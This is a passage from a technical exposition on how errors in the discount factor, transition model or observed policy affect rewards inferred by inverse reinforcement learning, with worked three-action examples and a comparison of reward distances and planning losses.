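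The discount result uses the earlier fact that shaping for one discount distorts a reward under another. Suppose the demonstrator uses a discount of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. Shaping the true reward at 0.9, with a potential of $x$ on one middle state, doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, but at 0.89 it adds $0.01x$ to each visit. A large positive $x$ and a large negative $x$ therefore give two possible true rewards with almost opposite policy orderings at 0.89, so the distance between them is close to 1. The demonstrator behaves identically under both, so the learner returns the same reward for both, and that reward must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. If we measure the distance at 0.9 instead, the error arises because the learner cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping at 0.89.

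Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but their formula gives an angle of 60° at that distance and puts orthogonal rewards about 0.71 apart. A guarantee that two rewards are at most 0.5 apart would still be very weak, since even $R_1$ and $R_3$ are only 0.19 apart.

The argument for transition probabilities is similar, with successor redistribution in place of shaping. An error at a single state and action is enough.

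These are worst cases, and they rely on extreme rewards. If the learner knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, then in the discount example $x$ is at most 20 and the spurious gain per visit is at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

Small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, even when the model of the demonstrator is exactly right. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's policies change continuously with the reward, as both softmax models' do, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can take any value short of the maximum. At $\beta = 1$, a softmax agent with rewards (0.03, 0.02, 0) picks the three actions 33.8%, 33.4% and 32.8% of the time. With the signs reversed, it picks them 32.9%, 33.2% and 33.9%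 of the time. An error of about one percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred ordering. Requiring the reward function to be large doesn't help, because (100.03, 100.02, 100) leads to the same behaviour as the first reward.

Very large gaps between rewards are also a problem, because a nearly optimal agent's behaviour reveals little about the rewards of the actions it rarely takes. The rewards (30, 20, 0) and (30, 0, 20) lead to nearly identical policies, but their halved distance is 0.65. In the three-action task, a learner can avoid both problems if the gaps are known to be neither too small nor too large.

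Even a correct model of the demonstrator and perfect data don't help if the reward is used under a different discount or different transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that each set of rewards that fit the data equally well then has a diameter of 1, the maximum. For a change of discount, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the transitions.

### Distances for the other notions

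Comparing the representatives $c(R)$ and $c(R')$ without normalising them gives a distance for a stronger notion of equivalence. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards have the same entropy-regularised policy at a fixed temperature. In the three-action task, $R_5$ is still at distance 0 from $R_1$, but $R_4$ is now at 2.16 and $R_3$ at 0.82. $R_3$ is closer to $R_1$ than $R_4$ is, even though $R_4$ ranks all policies correctly.

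We can define a distance that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies, for example by assigning 0 to such pairs and 1 to all others, but no such distance can bound a planner's regret from both above and below. The rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have the same optimal policy, as do (0.99, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). By the triangle inequality, the distance between (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) must then equal the distance between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The regret is 0.01 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and we can make the first regret as small as we like by replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1. The shared distance must be positive to bound the second regret from above, so it is too large to bound the first from below once the first is small enough.

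We can instead measure the loss directly. Lazzati and Metelli use a planning loss that is zero if two rewards have the same optimal policies, but it lacks two properties of a distance, symmetry and the triangle inequality. Symmetry fails because, as we saw, a planner can lose value if the learned reward adds a tie but not if it breaks one. The triangle inequality fails because halving a reward causes no planning loss but halves every loss then measured with the halved reward. Dividing by the range of values would fix that example but not the one with near-ties, where going from (1, 0, 0) to (0.99, 1, 0) in two steps gives losses of 0 and 0.01, while going directly gives a loss of 1. A series of changes with small planning losses can therefore produce a large loss overall, so we need to compare each new version of a reward with the original.
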